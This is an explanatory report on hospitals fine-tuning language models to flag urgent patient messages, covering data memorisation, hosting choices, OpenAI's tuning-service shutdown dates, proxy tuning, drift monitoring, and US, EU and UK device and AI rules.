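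A downloaded medical model can contain other people's records, memorised during earlier training. Li, Qian and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages Meditron-7B memorised during continued pretraining remained memorised after later fine-tuning. Those passages came from public guidelines, but there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would remove more of the patient notes a model had memorised.

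### A company's service or the hospital's own machines

A hospital can send its examples to a company that tunes and runs the model, or download an open model and do both itself.

| | Company's tuning service | Open model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Patient text | Goes to the company under a contract | Stays in the building |
| Hardware | None to buy | From one graphics card to a large server |
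| Access to the weights | Usually none | Full, so staff can inspect or repair them |
| Automatic safety checks | Depends on the company | None unless the hospital adds them |
| End of the model's life | The company decides | The hospital decides |

Privacy rules often determine where a tuned model is hosted, since many data agreements and hospital policies forbid sending clinical notes to an outside service. In *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026) give data protection as a reason for hosting open models at the university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany.

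Hardware costs vary widely. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, paid $400,000 for a server with eight NVIDIA H200 cards, according to *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025). The hospital also uses the server for research, training and automated coding. Griot and colleagues estimate that a hospital could run a smaller model for many of the same tasks on hardware costing less than $50,000. A triage model that answers Yes or No can run on even cheaper hardware.

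A company may also run checks that a small hospital would not think of. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, including self-harm instructions and illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers fail. These checks do not cover missed emergencies or wrong doses, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own tests.

### The end of OpenAI's tuning service

OpenAI and Microsoft both offered DPO for OpenAI's models by September 2025, when Savage and colleagues wrote that OpenAI did not. AliciaFrame (2025), in *June Fine-Tuning Updates*, announced on Microsoft's blog in July that customers could use DPO on GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions. A hospital could therefore have tuned a leading closed model with DPO before Savage and colleagues' paper came out.

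That opportunity did not last long. OpenAI is closing its tuning platform in steps, which its guide and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set out:

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down |
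| 6 January 2027 | Remaining customers can no longer start new jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions shut down |

A hospital that tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will be able to use the tuned model for about a week. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and it may sell some customers dedicated capacity beyond the shutdown date. It also scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could store and run tests, to close on 30 November 2026, so hospitals should keep their own copies of test sets and results.

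These dates apply to OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft, Google and Amazon set their own terms, and a blog post from 2025 is not reliable evidence of what they sell at the end of 2026. Before sending any data, a hospital should get written answers on which models and methods the company supports, how long a tuned model will keep running, how much notice customers get, and whether they can take the weights if they leave.

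### When the starting model is retired

When a company shuts down a base model, a hospital that tuned it still has its training examples but loses the tuned model. It can't transfer the tuning to another model, because LoRA's adjustments work only with the weights they were trained with.

The old examples also need checking before reuse. Some will rely on guidelines that have since changed, and the new model probably needs a different chat template. Preference pairs go out of date faster than SFT examples. If the rejected answers were the old model's own mistakes, the new model may never make them, and the clinic will have to collect new drafts and have clinicians correct them.

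The clinic should then try the new model with a good prompt, since tuning may no longer be necessary. If it is, the training may take only hours. Most of the work is repeating the accuracy and safety tests, setting a new cut-off for urgent messages and running the new model alongside the old one without acting on its output. Six months is enough if the labelled test messages already exist, and barely enough if they don't. The change may also bring legal duties.

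An open model avoids the retirement deadline because nobody else can switch it off. The hospital can keep using the same weights for years and replace them when it has a better model ready. But it has to keep the surrounding software secure, and the model's knowledge becomes more outdated over time.

### Carrying clinical knowledge to a newer model

In January 2026, Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues proposed Cross-Architecture Proxy Tuning (CAPT) in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*. CAPT uses an old clinical model to adapt a new general model without training the new one. It runs three models together: the new model, the old clinical model and the model the clinical one was built from.

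At each step, the new model proposes its 20 most likely next tokens. The software scores each of them by how much the old clinical training changed its probability:

score = log p(new model) + log p(old clinical model) − log p(old starting model)

Suppose the new model is writing a plan for a patient with a forearm graft, and the next word is what staff should monitor. It gives "cardiac" a probability of 0.30 and "perfusion", meaning blood flow, 0.20. Clinical training had multiplied the old model's probability for "perfusion" by 2.5, from 0.04 to 0.10, and halved it for "cardiac", from 0.10 to 0.05. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so "perfusion" scores 0.20 × 2.5 = 0.50, "cardiac" scores 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the software writes "perfusion". These probabilities are invented, but CAPT made this correction in one of the study's examples.

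The researchers combined Qwen3-30B with Me-LLaMA-13B, a clinical model built on Llama 2. They used two measures for each of six tasks, and the table gives one measure per task. For the first three tasks it is accuracy, and for the other three it is the share of outputs that a model judge rated free of risk.

| Task | Old clinical model | New general model | CAPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one statement follows from another | 53.5% | 85.0% | 88.5% |
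| Naming the medical specialty | 21.0% | 35.0% | 32.0% |
| Labelling follow-up actions | 78.5% | 54.0% | 58.0% |
| Treatment plans after procedures | 45.8% | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Summaries of radiology findings | 35.0% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| Summaries of a hospital stay | 14.1% | 30.0% | 31.0% |

CAPT beat the new model on eight of the 12 measures and did worse on four, so the paper's statement that CAPT "consistently outperforms" both models is too strong. Many of the differences are also small. The first three tasks had 200 test cases each and the others had 100, and the gain in the first row is seven questions.

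CAPT scored 17.6% higher on average than UniTE, a method that averages the probabilities of two models. It also scored 41.4% higher than an earlier method, proxy tuning, but that comparison is less informative because proxy tuning needs models that divide text into the same tokens, so it had to use Llama 2 instead of Qwen3.

CAPT makes most sense for a hospital that has spent heavily on continued pretraining. Training Me-LLaMA took 160 A100 GPUs, and a hospital would not want to repeat that for every new general model. A clinic with a few thousand labelled messages can retrain in an afternoon and would gain little from keeping three models in memory. CAPT also needs the old models to be running, so it can't be used with a tuned GPT-4.1 after OpenAI has shut it down.

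### Monitoring after launch

A model's weights stay the same after launch, but patients may start asking about a new drug, or the clinic may adopt a different guideline on fever. The gradual mismatch between the model and the conditions it is used in is called drift. Staff may not notice it, because the model's answers look as confident as before.

Many hospitals would rely on users to report problems, but the Brussels hospital's experience suggests that they won't get many reports. Its assistant answers staff questions inside the electronic health record. It uses the general model Qwen3-235B with retrieval and no fine-tuning, so it provides evidence about monitoring but not about tuned models. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians rated 47 of 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people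 held 14,910 conversations and left 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of answers.

The ratings were also hard to interpret. In the pilot, one physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but commented that it had described an eye operation wrongly. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which turned out to be true but missing from the notes. Some comments were very useful, such as those showing that the assistant couldn't see pathology reports. But a hospital can learn almost nothing about the number of errors from a low number of complaints. Griot and colleagues conclude that hospitals may need to sample conversations systematically or have a second model look for unsafe answers.

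The most important errors of the clinic's urgency model are among the messages it did not flag. Random sampling finds them slowly. If physicians read 50 unflagged messages a month and find no emergencies, the true rate could still be about 6%. The clinic can find more by also reading the messages that fell just below the cut-off and checking every patient who went to an emergency department within two days of an unflagged message. It still needs the random sample, because only that sample gives a fair estimate of the overall rate.

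Simple counts can give an earlier warning. Suppose the model usually flags 25 of the 250 messages that arrive in a working week. By chance alone, that number would fall below 16 or rise above 34 in only about one week in 20. If this happens two weeks in a row, the clinic has good reason to have physicians label a fresh batch. The clinic can track message length and the share of unusable replies in the same way.

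Griot and colleagues do not give thresholds for withdrawing a model, and the studies of tuned models described earlier never reached that stage. The clinic has to write its own rules, preferably before launch, when nobody is yet attached to the tool. These would be reasonable starting points:

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| A reply contains another patient's details | Switches the model off the same day |
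| A missed emergency harms a patient | Switches it off until physicians have found the cause |
| Recall on recent messages falls below the agreed minimum | Returns to the previous version or to staff alone |
| A guideline in the training data changes | Tests the affected messages, and adds a written rule until retraining |
| The company announces a retirement date | Starts work on a replacement that week |

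Switching off is only safe if staff can take over, so they need to keep practising triage without the model.

All of this depends on knowing which model version produced each answer, and the Brussels hospital keeps a formal record of this. Before an update, it tests the new version on MedQA and its own tasks, then gives it to a group of experienced physicians for a fixed period. The hospital waits for their feedback before releasing the version to everyone or rejecting it.

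The record for a tuned model should include the exact starting model, the training data, the prompt, the cut-off, any documents available for retrieval, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. If a physician later discovers that the model has been giving wrong advice about a drug, the clinic can find all the replies from that version and contact the patients who received them.

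## Which rules and guidance apply, and where they are silent

Suppose the clinic belongs to a hospital that tunes an open model to flag urgent patient messages. Whether most of the binding rules apply depends on what the tool is for, who acts on its output and whether anyone outside the hospital uses it. The main device rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom don't specify whether to use SFT or DPO, or what makes a good preference pair.

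### When the tool is a medical device in the United States

US law defines a medical device by its intended use, so software meant to help diagnose or treat disease can be one. In 2016 Congress passed a law excluding decision-support software from this definition if it meets four criteria. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets these criteria in non-binding guidance. The current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated 29 January 2026.

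The exclusion applies only if the software meets all four criteria:

| Criterion, in short | How the message tool does |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors | Passes on text alone |
| It works with medical information, such as symptoms or guidelines | Passes |
| It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it | Depends on who reads the flags |
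| The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely mainly on it | Doubtful for emergencies |

The tool could accidentally fail the first criterion if a patient attaches a photo of a rash and the model analyses it, because FDA treats the photo as a medical image regardless of why the patient took it. Analysing a series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor could also fail the criterion, because the series is a pattern, whereas a single blood pressure reading in a message is medical information.

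The third criterion requires that a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified the user to provide care. Some of the medical assistants and care coordinators who read messages first may not qualify. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients also fails this criterion, so a model that sent patients its own medical advice without review would be a device.

The criterion also excludes software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options, and a Yes or No label looks like one specific answer. However, FDA does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. FDA confirmed in a town hall on 11 March 2026, published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that this policy can cover a single risk score.

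The fourth criterion is the hardest for an urgency flag to meet. FDA reasons that a professional who must act at once has no time to check the basis for the software's output, and that people under pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Its examples of devices include software that detects signs of a stroke or sepsis in patient information and alerts staff. A tool meant to find signs of a heart attack in inbox messages looks very similar.

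Not every alert is a device, though. At the town hall, FDA staff said it depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis for the recommendation, and that even a warning of harm within 24 hours doesn't automatically fail this test. A tool that marks messages for a same-day reply might therefore pass, while one that pages a physician about chest pain probably wouldn't.

The staff also said that a language model can meet the fourth criterion if it lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation. FDA recommends telling users in plain language how the developer built and validated the software, whether the data represent their patients, and what information is missing in the current case. An answer of only Yes or No provides none of this. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because its users can't tell whether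 the development and validation data were independent.

The guidance comes no closer to model training than that example. It mentions AI methods only in passing and does not cover language models, fine-tuning or preference data.

The hospital should assume that its urgency flag is a device unless it gets a better-informed answer. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that developers can find it hard to determine whether a product is a device. The hospital can submit a 513(g) request, which asks FDA for a device determination, or discuss the criteria with the agency through its Q-Submission programme.

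According to HIT Consultant (2025), any tool that handles protected health information is subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. But as of June 2025, federal rules on disclosing a tool's logic and data inputs covered only tools supplied by developers of certified electronic health records, not tools that hospitals had built themselves.

### Retraining a device that FDA has authorised

A manufacturer normally has to apply to FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews specific future changes when it first authorises the device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new application. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts of a plan described in the December 2024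 version: a list of the planned changes, a method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

In the 2024 version, FDA recommends limiting the plan to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. The plan should state how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, what will trigger retraining, and how it will test the result and tell users. The manufacturer must compare the new version with both the original device and the latest one. If the new version misses the agreed standard and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change doesn't go ahead.

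The next table applies these limits to the message tool. The judgements are inferences, because FDA gives no example of this kind.

| Change the hospital wants | Could a plan cover it? |
|---|---|
| Repeat SFT every quarter on newly labelled messages from similar patients | Yes, if the plan sets the data rules and pass marks in advance |
| Improve recall for Spanish speakers with more examples | Probably, if they were in the original patient population |
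| Make a separate version for each of its clinics | Possibly, if the plan states which local conditions justify it |
| Add DPO after SFT | Only if the plan describes it; otherwise the hospital probably needs a new application |
| Replace the starting model with one not yet released | Doubtful, because nobody can specify the change in advance |
| Draft replies as well as flag messages | No, because this is a new use |

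FDA's advice on retraining doesn't mention SFT or DPO, but several of its general recommendations apply directly to fine-tuning. When clinicians' judgement supplies the correct labels, FDA recommends that the plan include a protocol for reaching that judgement. It also recommends controls against malicious additions to the training data. Its use of "tuning" can mislead readers from this field, because "tuning data" usually means the development data used to choose between versions of a model.

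One recommendation could cover lost safety behaviour. After a change, the manufacturer should confirm that the device still meets the specifications that the change was not meant to affect. This recommendation calls for the hospital to recheck after retraining that the model refuses harmful requests and refers emergencies, but only if the original written specifications include those behaviours.

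The plan is binding once FDA has authorised it. Departing from it would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and FDA can then seize it or seek an injunction. A tool that never goes through FDA's marketing review can't have an authorised plan, but the hospital can write a similar one for its own use.

### A model built and used in one US hospital

The hospital may hope to avoid these rules by using the model only in-house. BioWorld's *US Senate evaluates site-specific use of AI in health care* describes hospitals that tailor algorithms to their own patients and avoid FDA regulation because nobody distributes the software commercially.

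FDA's registration rules exempt licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their practice. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) applies the same idea to apps. A physician may build an app and let colleagues in the same group practice use it, but becomes a manufacturer by promoting it to other physicians.

A hospital may not count as such a practitioner. Lawyers writing in Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* argued in 2023 that a physician who writes an algorithm for personal use should be safe, but that a hospital that hires engineers to build one with physicians' input is not. They point out that state medical boards oversee physicians and cannot review software. They also list earlier cases where FDA asserted authority over healthcare providers that made or altered products,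 including hospitals that reprocessed single-use devices and laboratories that developed their own tests.

The laboratory example has weakened since then, because in March 2025 a federal court in Texas ruled that FDA had exceeded its authority and struck down its rule on laboratory-developed tests. That case concerned laboratory services, so it doesn't settle the position of hospital software. The lawyers' reading is still safer to plan around, because the exemption refers to practitioners, not institutions. A hospital that wants to rely on local use should get FDA's view in writing, especially if it plans to share the model with another hospital later.

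### The European Union's device rules and AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation normally requires software that informs diagnosis or treatment to have a conformity assessment and a CE mark, usually with an independent assessor. Article 5(5) exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself. According to *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation*, the exemption also covers modifying an existing system, which seems to include fine-tuning an open model.

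The conditions are strict, though none is specific to language models. The hospital needs a quality management system, and the device must meet the Regulation's general safety requirements. The hospital can't make the device on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. It must also justify why an equivalent device on the market can't meet its patients' needs. If a vendor sells a good triage tool in the hospital's language, showing that the in-house tool is cheaper may not be enough. The hospital must also publish a declaration about the device and review experience from its use.

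The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical records, human oversight, and checks on the quality and bias of training data. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to two dates, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The date for the message tool depends on how it comes to be high-risk:

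| Why the tool is high-risk | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| It is a medical device that needs an outside conformity assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| It is an "emergency healthcare patient triage" system, which the Act lists separately | 2 December 2027 |

So the later date applies to medical devices in general, but a triage tool could come under the earlier one. A portal for routine messages is not obviously emergency triage, but a tool that searches those messages for emergencies is harder to classify. The in-house exemption doesn't settle the matter, because a device that needs no outside assessment appears to fall outside the first row but could still fall within the second. The hospital would be wise to prepare for December 2027. It should also watch the Medical Device Regulation, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revisions that would change how the AI Act applies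 to medical devices.

The Act also treats the provider of a general model differently from the provider of a system built on it. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that someone who modifies a general model becomes a provider of that model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation of the original training. For a rough estimate, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Suppose a developer pretrained a model of 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, and the hospital fully fine-tunes it for three passes on 5,000 messages of 500 tokens each:

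original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

hospital's fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 7.5 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

The hospital uses about one two-millionth of the original computation, so it doesn't take on the general model provider's duties, such as publishing a summary of the pretraining data.

A hospital that develops an AI system, such as a triage system, and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if only its own staff use it. Someone who changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. A hospital can't pass those duties back to Google or Meta on the grounds that one of them trained the starting model.

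Preference pairs are training data, so the Act's rules on the origin, labelling and bias of data apply to them when the system is high-risk. But those rules don't address the factors that determine whether DPO works, such as whether the rejected answer is really wrong.

### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

In the United Kingdom, too, software with a medical purpose can be a device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. In Great Britain, the regulations mainly concern devices placed on the market, so a tool that a hospital makes and uses within the same legal entity generally falls outside them. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, including the in-house exemption.

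The English NHS also has two binding clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for organisations that make health software and DCB0160 for those that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. A hospital that fine-tunes and uses its own model would have to meet both. Weakened refusals and memorised patient details belong in the hazard log, but the standards leave the hospital to identify these hazards itself.

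In 2024 the World Health Organization published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models, which include chat models that also accept images. It makes separate recommendations for developers, for organisations that adapt a model for a particular service, and for those that deploy it. A hospital that tunes its own model belongs to the last two groups. The guidance treats fine-tuning as one way to adapt a model and recommends independent audits after release. It helps divide responsibility but doesn't explain how to choose a training method.

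### Reporting checklists and accreditation advice

TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting guideline for studies of language models in healthcare, is more specific about training than the device rules. Researchers who follow it report the fine-tuning procedure and the alignment strategy, for which the checklist gives reinforcement learning and DPO as examples. They also report how people labelled the data and what instructions the labellers had.

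A reporting guideline applies only to what researchers publish. A team could follow TRIPOD-LLM fully while using correct answers as the rejected ones in training, as long as it reported doing so. A hospital can still use the checklist as a free template for its own records.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training in how to use the tools. None of them covers the choice between SFT and DPO or preference data. A hospital could include a safety test after fine-tuning in its risk assessment or monitoring, but it would have to decide to do so on its own.

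### Model makers' terms

The most direct advice on choosing between SFT and DPO comes from a company, OpenAI, in the guide described earlier. OpenAI also suggests using thousands to tens of thousands of preference pairs, ranked consistently, so that reviewers who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. It lists compliance with legal, ethical and safety standards among the uses of DPO. But in the same guide, OpenAI warns that it does not intend its services for the "personalized treatment or diagnosis of any medical condition".

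That warning affects who bears the risk, though it isn't a law and doesn't determine whether a tool is a medical device. A hospital that tuned an OpenAI model to judge urgency would be using it for something close to diagnosis, and would struggle to blame OpenAI if the model missed a heart attack. Sorting messages by topic is much easier to defend under the same terms.

Open models also come with conditions. In its model card for the first MedGemma, Google says that developers must validate and adapt the model for their own use, and that its outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. The hospital should save a copy of the licence and model card for the exact version it downloads, since a later version may have different terms. It should also look for advice on preserving refusals during fine-tuning. The model's maker is well placed to supply a test for those refusals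 because it knows most about how it trained them.

### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah has tried another approach, in which human review decreases as a system builds up a record. On 5 October 2026 a state-approved pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described the pilot that month in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions". The oversight is what matters for the hospital, and it would work the same way whether or not a developer had fine-tuned the model.

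| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards |
| After that | Check a weekly sample |

The hospital could copy this, but it should count hazards instead of patients, because most messages contain no hazards. At the Medicaid sample's rate, physicians would need to check about 1,200 messages to find 100 hazards. At 50 messages a day, they would have to review every message for just under five weeks.

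It would also need a rule for retraining. A record of 500 safe decisions applies only to the version that made them, because another round of SFT or DPO produces a different model. A sensible rule would return the model to full review after any change of training method or starting model, and to a shorter period of review after routine retraining.

Utah's limits on the task probably protect patients as much as its review stages do, because a wrong choice from a short list of acne creams can cause only so much harm. The harm from a triage model isn't limited in this way, since any message it fails to flag could be an emergency.

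### Should fine-tuning have its own rules?

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US hospital rules, counts more than 1,451 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2025, and describes the legal framework as fragmented and reactive. Fine-tuning adds problems that a general reviewer may not know to look for, such as likelihood displacement, weakened refusals and memorised patient details. A hospital with a good quality system could miss all of these if nobody on its staff had read the research. With specific rules, hospitals would know to check for them.

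The opposing argument is that device and quality rules already cover what matters to patients. A missed emergency is equally dangerous after SFT, DPO or no tuning, and a regulator can judge the finished tool without knowing how the hospital trained it. Rules about methods also go out of date. A 2024 rule requiring DPO would have been a mistake, because DPO worsened the infertility model's diagnoses.

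Stricter rules can also discourage improvement. *Who moved my scan?* argues that the cost of reassessment almost always leads hospitals and companies to avoid retraining. Its example is ChestLink, an AI certified in Europe in 2022 to report on chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only for healthy patients. One product is weak evidence for "almost always", and change control plans exist partly to reduce this cost. But the concern is reasonable for a small hospital, which might keep an outdated triage model because updating it takes too much paperwork.

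The evidence on SFT and DPO is too thin for a regulator to prescribe either method, but it supports requiring a record of the training data and tests of the starting and tuned models on the same safety prompts. Both requirements would apply to any current or future training method, and a hospital could meet them in days. They would fit into existing device guidance as a page of examples, without a new law.

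### Where guidance is missing

| Step of the work | Existing guidance | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to tune | General advice from researchers and model makers | How large a gain justifies maintaining a tuned model | Medical societies |
| Choosing SFT or DPO | OpenAI's general advice; TRIPOD-LLM for reporting the choice | Clinical advice based on fair comparisons | Researchers first, then medical societies |
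| Building preference pairs | FDA's advice on data; the AI Act's data duties for high-risk systems | A standard for rejected answers and for disagreement between reviewers | Standards bodies, with clinicians |
| Testing accuracy | Device rules; NHS safety standards | An acceptable rate of missed emergencies | Medical societies, with patients |
| Testing safety after tuning | General duties to manage risk | A named before-and-after test, with a pass mark | Device regulators and model makers |
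| Protecting patient data | HIPAA; EU and UK data protection law | An agreed test for memorised records | Privacy regulators |
| Using a model in one hospital | The EU's in-house exemption; the US exemption for practitioners | A clear US position on software that hospitals build | FDA or Congress |
| Introducing the tool | The Joint Commission's voluntary guidance; Utah's stages as a model | Stages based on the number of emergencies reviewed | State regulators and accreditors |
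| Retraining | FDA's change control plans | Whether a plan can cover a new training method or starting model | FDA, through worked examples |
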